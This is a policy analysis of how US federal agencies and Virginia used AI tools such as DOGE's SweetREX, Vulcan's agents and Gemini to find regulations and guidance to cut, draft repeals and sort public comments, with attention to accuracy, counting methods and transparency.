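There is little public evidence that other agencies adopted DOGE's deregulation tool. The sugar and prune examples in HUD's reviewer guide suggest that someone had run it on at least a few Agriculture Department rules. That department completed 73 deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025, but nothing published links them to the tool. DOGE's use of AI to review grants is better documented. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether National Endowment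 for the Humanities grants involved diversity programmes. This shows that DOGE was willing to use very brief AI judgements in decisions about cuts, but it isn't evidence about regulations.

Political opposition may have been a bigger obstacle than finding rules to cut. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that large-scale deregulation is politically difficult partly because established companies often want to keep rules that make it expensive for competitors to enter their market. Even if an AI tool identified such a rule, officials would still have to overcome opposition from those companies.

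## AI review of guidance documents at the GSA and Veterans Affairs

In early 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviewed their own documents for agreement with the new president's priorities. Much of the text was guidance, such as directives, memos and handbooks. DOGE, by contrast, presented its tool as a check on whether regulations were lawful and worth their cost.

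An agency can withdraw guidance much faster than it can repeal a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act generally exempts policy statements and interpretations of the law from notice and comment, so an agency head can often end a policy by signing a memo. Even a direct final rule gives outsiders some time to object before it takes effect, but they may not learn that guidance has been withdrawn until afterwards.

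Guidance can still matter a great deal to the people it concerns. In March 2025 VA rescinded Directive 1341 in an internal memo seen by NPR, according to Michigan Public (2025). The directive detailed the care that transgender veterans could receive at VA facilities and told staff to use the pronouns veterans preferred. Nothing links the decision to AI.

Most withdrawals are more routine. The Department of Veterans Affairs publishes a list of its rescission notices, and those from 2017 include directives on payroll administration and internal financial controls. Asking for public comment on each of these would waste time. An agency can bind itself to a stricter procedure, but a later administration can undo that. HUD removed its regulations on how it issued guidance after President Biden revoked the executive order that prompted them (HUD, 2021).

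### The GSA playbook

The GSA manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. In its *Policy Review Playbook*, published in February 2025, GSA (2025) set out six steps for bringing an agency's policies into line with "Trump Administration priorities":

1. Appoint a programme manager with the authority to lead the review.
2. Build a shared spreadsheet, called a tracker, and decide how to measure success.
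3. Name two contacts in each office to fill in the tracker.
4. Sort the documents by how soon the agency can act on them.
5. Use automation to find documents that new executive orders may affect.
6. Keep monitoring new orders and comparing them with existing policies.

The playbook's fourth step puts "quick wins" first, meaning changes that take less than 30 days. The office that owns a document proposes to revise or rescind it, the agency head issues a memo, and the office carries out the change, all within the agency. Changes that take up to six months get a "deeper dive" into their downstream effects, and the slowest group includes anything that needs a rulemaking or an act of Congress. This order suits an agency that wants early results, but a document that is easy to withdraw may still be one that many people use, and the playbook schedules the closer look at side effects only for the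 slower changes.

The tracker covers 23 types of document, from regulations to training courses. For each document, staff record whether the underlying authority requires the activity or only allows it, a distinction that HUD's reviewer guide had blurred. They also record who has the power to make the change and which of the GSA administrator's goals it serves. Those goals include cutting costs, owning less building space, removing red tape, and having fewer policies on climate and on diversity, equity and inclusion. The tracker has a column for notes, but none for who uses the document or what might go wrong without it.

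GSA recommended starting with simple automation that would find broken links, count the words in each document and search for key terms from selected executive orders, such as the one titled "Defending Women". A keyword search finds documents on the same subject as an order, whether or not they conflict with it.

AI came under the "long term" heading. It would sort the administration's new documents into categories so that the tracker could match them with existing policies and alert the offices responsible. In the sixth step, trained models would compare new orders with existing policies, identify conflicts and help rank possible changes by how much they would benefit the administration's priorities. GSA also warned that the policy then in force limited the use of generative AI on non-public documents, which would have ruled out much internal material.

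The playbook's covering email, in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Policy Playbook Review* (2025), invited agency heads to carry out a similar review and report their progress. The playbook itself put AI after the keyword searches. Democracy Forward overstates this when it describes the playbook as confirmation that the administration directed agencies to "rapidly employ AI" in deregulation.

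### What GSA counted

GSA told the other agencies on 21 February that it had withdrawn or changed 36 policies and cut or rewritten 100,286 words of "regulation". A dashboard in the playbook shows the same two totals. GSA labelled the dashboard a sample, but the match suggests that its figures are real.

| | Documents | Words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed | 1,323 | not given |
| Needing no action | 920 | not given |
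| Rescinded | 27 | 76,309 |
| Revised | 9 | 23,977 |

The remaining 367 documents were presumably awaiting a decision. GSA had changed about 3% of what it reviewed and cleared 70%, so this first round was much more selective than DOGE's plan to delete half of all regulations. GSA may not have used AI in this round, since it had finished these changes while still describing AI as a long-term step.

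GSA called the text it counted "regulation", although its tracker also covers memos, websites and training courses. The tracker gives one word count per document, so GSA may have counted all nine revised documents in full even if it changed only a paragraph in each.

Some of the documents GSA withdrew early on were only loosely connected to the orders it cited. The connection was clear in a memo dated 30 January, in which GSA (2025) declared that two of the president's orders, one of them on energy, superseded its policy on the climate crisis. A companion memo cited the same two orders against guidance on sustainable transport for official trips and against a document on supplying IT devices, whose title does not suggest any conflict with them. In another memo, GSA cited the order against DEI programmes but described the affected documents as "climate- and sustainability-related", apparently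 because someone had reused the wording of the climate memos.

### Seven thousand documents at Veterans Affairs

VA's review began when OIRA asked the department to check all its "sub-regulatory materials" (guidance and other documents that rank below regulations) for inconsistencies with the administration's priorities and executive orders. VA relayed the request in a memo of 3 April 2025. The technology magazine Wired obtained the memo and asked the department about it.

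In *WIRED question on VA use of AI*, Syrek, Kasperowicz and Burch (2025) discussed how to reply to a press inquiry. Kasperowicz, who handled the inquiry, drafted a statement that VA was using AI to search thousands of documents from previous administrations for policies that broke the law or the Constitution, did not serve veterans' interests, or were "inconsistent with Trump Administration priorities". Staff would then decide which ones to revise, rescind or reverse.

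Christopher Syrek, the chief of staff, wanted to check that the department had successfully used AI and "didn't end up actually having to do the searches manually". If so, he was happy with the statement. Kasperowicz understood that AI had helped sift more than 7,000 documents into "a pile of a few hundred that we looked at for adjustments", and he asked Jennifer Burch, who had run the project, to confirm this. She replied, "Yes we used AI to assist us with finding sub-regulatory documents."

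Her answer confirms less than the press statement. Finding sub-regulatory documents could mean judging which policies conflicted with the president's priorities, or it could mean picking out the guidance from many other files. An error in the second task would be easy to spot, because anyone can see whether a file is a directive.

The documents staff looked at made up about 4% of the total, if there were 300 of them. The emails do not show how many staff changed or whether anyone checked a sample of the other 6,700 or so. Outsiders therefore can't work out the search's precision or recall, as with the HHS clean-up.

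According to Democracy Forward, VA has not disclosed which AI tool it used, what instructions it gave the tool or what safeguards it had. The group also notes that VA's chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, wrote that the department had "very few AI experts". He wrote this in an email asking the GSA to let him keep one of them, so he had good reason to stress the shortage.

Outside experts can find errors in an AI review once they have its prompts, as they did with a separate project at VA. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts that DOGE had used to review the department's contracts. The experts it consulted found that the model had not read the whole of each contract and had valued about 1,100 agreements at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars. These errors don't show that the policy review was equally poor.

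### A test without an answer key

Measuring a model's accuracy requires a set of right answers. Stanford's researchers could read a provision of San Francisco's code and establish whether it required a report. Parts of VA's test allow something similar. It can be hard to decide whether a policy is unlawful, but lawyers can argue about it from agreed materials and a court can eventually settle it. But whether a policy serves veterans' interests depends partly on evidence, such as how patients fared under it, and partly on which interests matter most.

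Consistency with a president's priorities is harder to score. Suppose a VA document tells clinics to review older patients' prescriptions every spring, because some drugs make heatstroke more likely, and its introduction cites climate change. One official might delete the introduction and keep the prescription reviews. Another might withdraw the whole document as climate policy, and a third might see no conflict. If the model flags the document, nothing in the text makes the flag right or wrong.

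The priorities can also conflict with one another. GSA's tracker lists both cutting costs and making it easier to do business with the government as goals. Keeping a telephone line open for small suppliers serves the second goal but works against the first. A policy's fit with the priorities can change even if its text doesn't. A policy written to carry out one president's order no longer fits once a successor revokes that order.

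An agency could still test a model on direct conflicts, where an order forbids what a document requires, if it separated them from looser differences of emphasis. Lawyers would probably agree on most of the direct conflicts. The agency could also ask two senior officials to sort the same 200 documents independently. If they agreed on only 140 (70%), a model that matched one of them 75% of the time would do about as well as the other official. That score would measure how well the model predicted one official's choices, and the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the priorities changed.

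Reviewing documents for political alignment also changes what counts as bias, because a political preference is part of the task. SweetREX's legal criteria had answers that did not depend on what DOGE wanted, so a prompt that pushed the model towards deletion would have made it less accurate.

Supporters of such reviews can reply that an elected president is entitled to set policy within the law. Guidance largely describes how an administration intends to use the discretion Congress left it, and voters who elect a new president expect some policies to change. Presidents of both parties make such changes. In February 2021, HUD issued a document to carry out an order President Biden had signed the month before, and the department withdrew the document under President Trump in 2025. If officials are going to look through thousands of old documents anyway, software that shortens the search saves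 public money.

The reply is a good answer to the objection that political review is improper in itself. It doesn't justify withdrawing a document that the software has misread, because that carries out nobody's policy. A president's priorities also can't override a statute, so an agency that is legally required to provide a service must keep providing it after the guidance is withdrawn. VA's test looked for legal defects and political disagreement in a single search. Staff would need to know which of the two got a document flagged, because legal defects need a lawyer's review and political disagreement needs a decision by someone accountable for policy.

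### HUD's delayed notices

An agency can withdraw guidance months before officially announcing the withdrawal. John Gibbs was a senior official in HUD's Office of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity (FHEO). On 17 September 2025, in *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025), he told the office and the outside groups it funds that several fair housing guidance documents no longer applied, effective "upon receipt". HUD announced the withdrawal in the Federal Register 201 days later, on 6 April 2026, in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026).

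The eight documents in the notice covered subjects such as assistance animals, online housing advertisements, criminal records and help for people with limited English. Gibbs had listed nine, with a second entry on criminal records under a similar title, so he may have listed one document twice.

Specialists could read about the memo on 7 October, within three weeks, in the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2025). But a tenant or small landlord who relied on the Federal Register would not have learned of it for more than six months. On 3 April, Oberdorfer (2026), in *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices*, still told members of a housing officials' association that the notice "would remove" the documents from use, although they had been out of use since September.

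HUD took even longer to publish a second batch of withdrawals. *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025), by HUD's general counsel, listed 13 documents that no longer expressed his office's position, including one that he withdrew only in part. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) reported that HUD published the withdrawal notice on 17 July 2026, 295 days after its effective date of 25 September 2025. Woll cited changes in case law, executive orders and agency priorities, but according to Housing Online, the published notice applied the three criteria that HUD had used in April.

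Under those criteria, HUD keeps guidance only if a statute prescribes it, its interpretation is consistent with the law, and it reduces the burden of compliance. Read literally, the test would remove nearly all guidance, because Congress seldom orders an agency to publish a particular piece of advice. An accurate leaflet that saved heater makers money by explaining how to test a tip-over switch would fail if no statute required it. HUD also wrote that it would reissue guidance it found necessary, so it may apply the test less strictly.

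HUD decided that people's reliance on the documents was not a reason to keep them, reasoning that people understand guidance is not binding. Yet in the same notice it urged anyone who had followed the old guidance in ways that might have broken the Fair Housing Act to correct the problem at once, so it evidently expected that some people had acted on its advice. NLIHC's *HUD Publishes Notice Removing Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2026), from a group that campaigns for low-income housing, describes the documents as non-binding but useful as benchmarks for landlords and advocates.

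HUD went further after the two documents on assistance animals were withdrawn. Under HUD's guidance, landlords had for nearly two decades generally had to accept emotional support animals without charging pet fees. HUD ended that protection in an internal memo on 22 May 2026, according to *An Enforcement Agency That Won’t Enforce* by DREDF, a disability rights group that opposes the change.

No public record links either batch of withdrawals to SweetREX or any other AI tool. HUD checked whether a statute prescribes the guidance, which resembles the check SweetREX performs on regulations. But HUD based both reviews on the same executive orders, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it used AI on the guidance. The delay in telling the public did not depend on AI. HUD could have published Gibbs's memo in September, since the notice it issued in April repeats much of the text.

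## Virginia's statewide review with AI agents

On 11 July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican with six months left in office, signed Executive Order 51, which extended AI review to the regulations and guidance of Virginia's entire state government, covering 66 agencies. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2025) says the AI tool is to find regulations that contradict their statutes, redundant text and wording that could be simpler.

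"Agentic" AI works towards a goal with little supervision, taking a series of steps such as searching a database and comparing what it finds. Virginia's agents worked this way only when researching the law and drafting suggestions. According to Youngkin's spokesman, an earlier order requires a human to make the final decision (Creitz, 2025, *Youngkin unleashes cutting-edge AI technology*).

The supplier, a start-up called Vulcan Technologies, had a $150,000 contract for a three-month trial from 1 May, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*. Tanner Jones, Vulcan's chief executive, said the company had underbid Deloitte, which built Ohio's tool, by a factor of ten (Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025)). The trial had been running for ten weeks when Youngkin signed the order, so in practice the order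 mainly made agencies respond to the results.

### What agencies had to do

The Office of Regulatory Management (ORM), a team of four in the governor's office, commissioned the AI analysis and prepared a report on each agency's regulations and guidance. Agencies then had four weeks to say what they planned to change, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. Agency staff decided which suggestions to adopt. ORM oversaw the pilot with another office and kept the statewide tally of reductions. It also reviewed the resulting regulatory changes, as it did all others.

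The order also changed the reviews that Virginia law requires agencies to make of each regulation every four years. For reviews after 31 December 2025, agencies had to use AI to examine four things, which Reason lists:

- how far a statute sanctions the regulation
- whether it is redundant or conflicts with other laws
- how it compares with regulations in surrounding states
- whether fewer words would achieve the same purpose

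None of these addresses whether the regulation's purpose still holds. According to the Lexington Institute's *Virginia Unleashes AI to Eliminate Unnecessary Government Regulations*, agencies had to consider that anyway, because existing law, which the order quotes, required them to determine the "continued need" for each regulation. But the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) says that agencies had often skipped these reviews or simply asserted that their regulations remained necessary. An AI analysis would at least give agencies something specific to respond to.

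### How the agents sorted the code

Vulcan put Virginia's regulations, the relevant statutes and court decisions into one database and divided the regulations into separate provisions. Thousands of agents then worked in parallel to determine what the state could change and drafted possible changes, Jones said in VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025).

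Reeve Bull, who ran ORM at the time, explains the sorting in a later article, *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, using fees as an example. A $100 fee is mandatory if a statute sets that amount, and discretionary if the statute requires a fee without naming an amount. If the statute allows only $100 and the agency charges $200, the agency has exceeded its authority and must correct the overcharge.

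This design is better than the one in HUD's reviewer guide, which treated a section that no statute requires as if it had no statutory basis. If Virginia's tool worked as Bull describes, it would classify the invented heater rule as discretionary. The agency would still have to decide whether five seconds was a sensible limit.

To help with that decision, the tool compared Virginia's rules with those of other states and produced a "heat map" of possible cuts. Bull called this its "most revolutionary aspect" in Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements*. For instance, Virginia required 1,000 hours of training for barbers and cosmetologists, while another state might require only 800. Looking up such figures by hand for every trade takes a long time.

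Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, doubted that such comparisons could show how strict a rule ought to be. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025) summarises his exchange with Bull, who replied that if a laxer state has no complaints and no evidence of harm, the stricter state has good reason to look again. That seems a good reason to review the rule, but the laxer state may be benefiting from its neighbour's rule. If heater makers sell one model everywhere, a state that doesn't require a tip-over switch will get heaters with one anyway, and its low number of fires won't show that the rule is useless.

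The tool also estimated costs and benefits. Bull reports that a very preliminary estimate took about 20 seconds, and one based on a web search for studies took 15 to 20 minutes. When the tool found no source, it produced a guess and labeled it as one. Bull acknowledges that public versions of these models tend to be "eager to please" but says his team overrode this fairly easily. He gives no test results to support that claim.

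Jones told Reason that the tool was neutral, "an administrative lawyer in a box". But when he described the company's purpose to VPM News, he said AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state". A supplier with strong political views can still build an accurate tool, but those views give buyers more reason to test it themselves.

### What counts as streamlined

Virginia had been cutting regulations for years before it hired Vulcan. In 2018 the legislature told two agencies to reduce their requirements by 25% and the others to count theirs, according to Bull and McLaughlin's *The Virginia Model* (2026). Governor Youngkin extended the 25% target to all agencies in 2022, and the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) set common rules for counting requirements the next year.

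The starting count of 335,511 covers only requirements that state agencies had chosen to impose on outsiders. It excludes requirements that a statute dictates and those that bind only the agency itself. ORM's claim to have streamlined "35% of the regulations" therefore means 35% of these discretionary requirements.

Each duty counts separately, so a rule that requires a heater maker to fit a switch, attach a label and keep test records contains three requirements. It would contain only one if the maker could choose any one of the three. Agencies had to consider a provision's legal effect as well as its wording. This makes it harder to lower the count by substituting synonyms, which one Ohio agency had said it could do.

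An agency also earned partial credit for making a requirement less demanding. When the state cut cosmetologists' training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, ORM credited the licensing board with a third of the requirements involved. This seems fairer than Ohio's method, which would have given no credit for the same change. But it means that a requirement counted as "streamlined" may still be in force, and partial credit can make a large difference to the total.

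The housing department received by far the largest such credit. It had counted 161,262 discretionary requirements, mostly in building and fire codes, and judged 98.5% of them critical to public health, safety and welfare. That left only about 2,400 that it could readily delete. Instead, the department estimated that Virginia's amendments to the national model code saved $24,102 on the construction of a typical house. It divided this by $93,870, an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of a new home, and got 25.7%. If ORM applied that percentage to the whole count, it credited the department with about 41,400 requirements, over a third of the final statewide total, though most of the department's requirements stayed in force.

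ORM added a percentage of dollars to a count of duties, so the total doesn't measure either costs or duties. The method still has some logic, since a builder cares more about the cost of a house than about how often the code uses "shall".

Over 57,000 of the reductions came from documents, such as private technical standards, that agencies had made binding by referring to them. Virginia passed its 25% target in June 2025, when the energy department dropped a document with more than 6,600 requirements, according to Bull (2025), in *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights*. That decision added about two percentage points to the reduction.

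Agencies had stopped enforcing some of these documents and had made others binding by mistake. Removing them helps people find out what the law is, especially since some standards are available only to those who pay, but it saves little money if nobody was following them. Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point to VPM News about counting pages and words, many of which "nobody reads anymore".

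The housing and transport agencies made 92,010 of the 119,784 reductions. The other agencies together cut about 28% of their requirements, so the state would have met its 25% target without those two. Results varied widely, with the education department cutting 61% of its requirements and the health department less than 1%.

Guidance had a separate target, measured in words. Eleven agencies removed everything they had listed as guidance on the state's regulatory website, usually because it did not meet the legal definition, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025). Those agencies had listed about 2.7 million words, nearly a quarter of the 12 million that ORM counts as cut. Reclassifying a document may tidy the website, but it does not reduce the reading for people who still need the document.

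### Where the $1.4 billion comes from

Youngkin's spokesman told Creitz that agencies calculated the savings from their own changes. More than half of the total savings comes from the building code. Bull and McLaughlin multiply the saving of about $24,000 a house by 30,000 new houses a year to get $723 million. They attribute nearly $180 million to faster professional licensing and $123 million to simpler stormwater permits.

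The housing figure covers only savings in construction costs, so it leaves out, for example, any increase in heating bills from the lower insulation standards. It is also measured against the national model code, so it may include costs that Virginia's builders had never paid. The most recent model code required sprinklers in townhouses, at roughly $10,000 a home, and Virginia left that requirement out. This saves a buyer roughly $10,000 compared with the model code, but it doesn't lower the price of a townhouse if builders weren't installing sprinklers before.

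Virginia also allowed narrower and steeper stairs. Philip Agee, a professor of construction at Virginia Tech, told VPM News that someone should study how the altered buildings perform, because officials tend to make such changes without checking the results later.

### Before and after the order

Bull told the July 2025 conference that ORM had achieved its results so far without AI. The table shows the state's totals before and after the order. The January 2025 figures come from a newsletter by the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (2025). The July figures come from *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Achieving 25% Reduction Target for Regulatory Requirements*, which the Office of the Governor of Virginia issued three days before the order. The January 2026 figures come from ORM's final report.

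| | Requirements streamlined | Guidance words cut | Estimated yearly saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | over 21% | over 41% | not given |
| July 2025 | 26.8% | 47.9% | $1.2 billion |
| January 2026 | 35.7% | 49.7% | $1.4 billion |

About three-quarters of the reduction in requirements came before the order. The reduction grew by 8.9 percentage points after it, or roughly 30,000 requirements. Cuts to guidance after the order came to about 430,000 words, less than 4% of the 12 million.

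These figures are upper limits on what the AI contributed, because agencies also continued their earlier work. On 8 July, three days before he signed the order, Youngkin said the state was on track for 33%, according to Reason. If that forecast did not depend on the pilot, only the last 2.7 percentage points, about 9,000 requirements, went beyond what he expected without it. Virginia's ordinary rulemaking also has three stages, so many of the changes that agencies completed by January had probably begun before they saw the AI report.

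ORM's final report gives another reason to think the tool had little effect on guidance in the time available. The tool usually suggested shortening a document by 10% to 50%, but agencies made almost all their cuts by removing whole documents. Many agencies wanted to act on more of the tool's suggestions but didn't have time. ORM thought they could eventually cut another 20% of the remaining words, or about 2.4 million.

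The governor's office had also expected the tool to help agencies that were struggling to reach 25%. By January, 20 of the 66 agencies still had not reached it. Some may have had good reasons to keep their requirements, which an accurate review should have confirmed.

The pilot could still have been a bargain. If it produced 1% of the extra $200 million in claimed yearly savings, that would be $2 million a year, over 13 times the contract price, though that price excludes the time staff spent on the results. Bull also argued that a state starting with this kind of analysis could move faster than Virginia, which took three years to reach 25%. That is plausible, because such a state would know from the start which requirements it was free to change.

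### What the state published about accuracy

ORM called the pilot "highly successful", but neither its final report nor Bull's article gives an error rate, the number of findings or the share agencies accepted. Neither reproduces any findings. The excessive fee and the 800-hour curriculum are examples of what the tool might find. Jones gave Route Fifty a similar example, a $300 fine where the statute sets $200, without naming an agency that charged it.

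ORM did disclose one source of error. Every section of Virginia's code cites at least one statute, but the citations tend to omit provisions in the state budget and almost never include federal requirements. The tool therefore has to search all state and federal law, which is slow and, according to the report, "prone to producing false positives".

Suppose a section requires nursing homes to keep records for seven years. The state statute it cites lets the agency set record-keeping rules, but a federal funding programme requires the seven years. A tool that misses the federal requirement will classify the section as discretionary, and if the agency then shortens the period, it could put the funding at risk. SweetREX, the HUD tool, relied on the same kind of citation list. ORM recommended that agencies complete their citations, which would help human reviewers as much as software.

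Virginia was well placed to measure the tool's errors because its agencies had already reviewed their regulations by hand and recorded which requirements came from statutes and which were their own choice. ORM could have compared the tool's labels with the agencies' and asked lawyers to settle a sample of the disagreements. Stanford researchers did something similar with STARA and found that many of its apparent errors were mistakes in the official answers.

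The state did have a general approval process for AI. Agencies submitted proposed uses to a registry run by the state's IT agency, which approved them if it expected a "positive outcome for citizens". Researchers studying the registry heard that different teams at the IT agency might answer the same question differently, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025). Coglianese wanted a more demanding process for regulatory review. He told VPM News that governments should test several models or versions and keep checking how they perform, with closer scrutiny when the potential effects are more serious.

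Bull also confirmed to VPM News that the AI effort would shrink the state's workforce. Agencies that already lacked time to work through the tool's suggestions would then have fewer people to check them.

### The next governor ends the pilot

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, became governor in January 2026. One of her first orders gave agencies 90 days to identify budget, policy or regulatory changes that would lower costs for Virginians, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2026). She left Youngkin's AI order in place for another five months.

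She rescinded it on 30 June, effective the next day, so the duty to use AI in four-year reviews lasted six months. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026) also cancelled Youngkin's 2022 order, all guidance on the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot", and the manuals that told agencies how to count requirements and estimate costs. It refers to the "former" Office of Regulatory Management.

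Spanberger's order does not assess the tool's accuracy, so the pilot's cancellation is not evidence that it failed. The order keeps the four-year reviews and directs agencies to consider the continued need for a rule, complaints and comments about it, its complexity, its overlap with other laws, and changes in technology or the economy. It does not forbid the use of AI, so an agency could still use a model to look for overlap, but it no longer has to.

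The reviews also keep several human checks. Agencies must allow at least 21 days for public comment and publish their findings within 120 days after comments close. The attorney general's office checks that each regulation has statutory authority, and the governor or her representative decides whether it is necessary and clearly written. Rescinding Youngkin's orders did not restore the requirements agencies had already removed.

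### Interest from other states

According to ORM's final report, Texas, Indiana, Alaska and South Carolina have adopted some version of Virginia's approach. That approach includes a central review office, cost estimates and reduction targets, so a state can adopt it without using AI.

In South Carolina, a political action committee called DOGESC announced in 2025 that it would launch a tool to compare regulations with their statutes, flag mismatches and rewrite the rules in plain English. Its founder told Route Fifty that it was talking to Vulcan and other suppliers. Despite its name, DOGESC is not a state agency, so it can publish a list of rules it thinks should be repealed but can't require agencies to respond.

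## AI drafting of repeals and sorting of public comments

An agency can still catch a mistake after a rule has been marked for deletion, while it is writing its proposal or answering comments. A lawyer who has to explain why the hypothetical heater rule is no longer needed will probably look up its preamble and find the figure of 400 fires a year. If the lawyer doesn't, a fire chief may mention the fires in a comment.

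Federal agencies have also begun using LLMs for later stages of the repeal process. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the repeal documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026).

### Gemini at the Transportation Department

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini writing a proposed rule. One of them told ProPublica that the presenter had said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use AI to write rules. The plan was for rules in general, which would include repeals.

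Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted staff to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, though writing a complex rule can take months or years. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

A 20-minute draft would leave nearly all of the 30 days for checking, which could be an improvement on a rushed human draft. But Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", which suggests he wanted to use the time saved to issue more rules. The department has fewer people to check them. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

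For the demonstration, the presenter gave Gemini a topic suggested by someone in the audience. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. In a repeal, that text is short, often just an instruction to remove a section, and most of the document is the preamble. The presenter reportedly described most preamble text as "word salad" that Gemini could easily write.

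Some of the text in a rule is routine, such as the statements about paperwork and small businesses that appear in nearly every rule. But if Gemini also writes plausible reasons for the rule that nobody at the department had, those reasons will mislead anyone who reviews the decision in ten years about why the department made it.

Three people said the presenter was not very worried about invented facts because staff would be there to catch them. One employee took this to mean their job would be proofreading. Proofreading won't reveal that Gemini left out an accident study the proofreader has never heard of, though it can catch a garbled sentence or a fake citation.

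Several employees objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject and the case law, and one called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The comparison underrates what current models can do with a legal document, but his main worry was that people would get hurt if the department moved too fast.

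An employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing. Neither the department nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's request for comment.

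### What SweetREX was meant to write

DOGE planned for SweetREX to handle the same stages at HUD. According to the slides and reviewer guide that HUD released, a lawyer would upload the spreadsheet of proposed deletions after staff had filled it in, and would receive a marked-up copy of the regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule. DOGE supplied both kinds of rule because the extra effort was "minimal", and told lawyers that they would need to edit them.

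When the comment period ended, the lawyer would ask for an analysis. SweetREX would group the comments by argument and summarise each group, and the legal team could combine groups before choosing which arguments to use in the final rule. The software would then email a draft of that rule within a few minutes. Another chart in the same records shows programme staff writing the first draft instead, so DOGE may have changed its plans for how much to automate.

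The comment analysis was due in August 2025 and the final-rule drafting in September. The released records do not show whether HUD used either.

DOGE estimated how many hours staff would spend on each regulatory section with and without the tool. The totals below come from FedScoop. The fourth row is the remainder after subtracting the three legal tasks, and it probably covers legal research and choosing which sections to keep.

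| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drafting the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analysing and answering comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Other work | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 36 | 2.4 |

The slide's heading and columns indicate that the totals cover the whole process for one section, although FedScoop treats them as the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments. The totals also match the 3.6 million hours estimated for reviewing 100,000 regulations by hand.

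DOGE estimated the work on comments per section, which is odd because people comment on a whole proposal. If a proposal covers 20 sections and attracts 100,000 comments, DOGE's figures allow 200 hours to handle them by hand, or about seven seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's baseline was "wildly incorrect", since the job often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. If so, software that did the job properly would save more time than DOGE claimed, but the mistake suggests that DOGE had not timed any real rulemakings.

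With SweetREX, staff would have four hours for the comments on the same proposal, enough to read the summaries and perhaps a few hundred comments. They would have to rely on the software for the rest.

### Agencies that sort comments with AI

Agencies have long sorted public comments into categories. Cary Coglianese, the regulation scholar who had urged testing in Virginia, recalled at a July 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. He thinks software now does this quickly and "rather effectively", Government Executive reported. HHS published lessons from a pilot that used LLMs to analyze comments in 2024, before the current administration took office.

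By August 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, according to the report excerpted by SEJ. The Transportation Department was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

What happened at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is much less clear. In 2025, it proposed a new job category that would strip about 50,000 federal workers of civil service protections. About 95% of the comments opposed it, according to FedManager's *Schedule F Rebrand Attracts Overwhelming Opposition as Comment Period Closes* (2025). In the final rule, OPM put the number of comments at 40,500.

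Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said in September 2025 that analysing comments was the "obvious" use for AI at the agency. "We do not need to hand read 40,000 comments," he told a reporter, according to Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees’ computers* (2025). Judging by the number, he seems to have meant the comments on the civil service rule. But he was describing a plan, and he said in the same interview that OPM was "barely doing anything" with AI.

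Democracy Forward had already asked OPM for its AI "inputs and outputs" on the rule and later sued for the records. In the government's answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), OPM admits receiving the request but neither confirms nor denies using AI on the comments.

OPM staff could have read all 40,500 comments. At two minutes each, this would have taken 1,350 hours, or about two-thirds of one person's working year, which seems reasonable for a rule affecting 50,000 jobs.

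### When hundreds of thousands of people comment

The argument for using software to sort comments gets stronger as the number of comments grows. However, Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, report that few proposals attract 100,000 comments. Two recent exceptions were a change to the rules for federal grants and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count and where.

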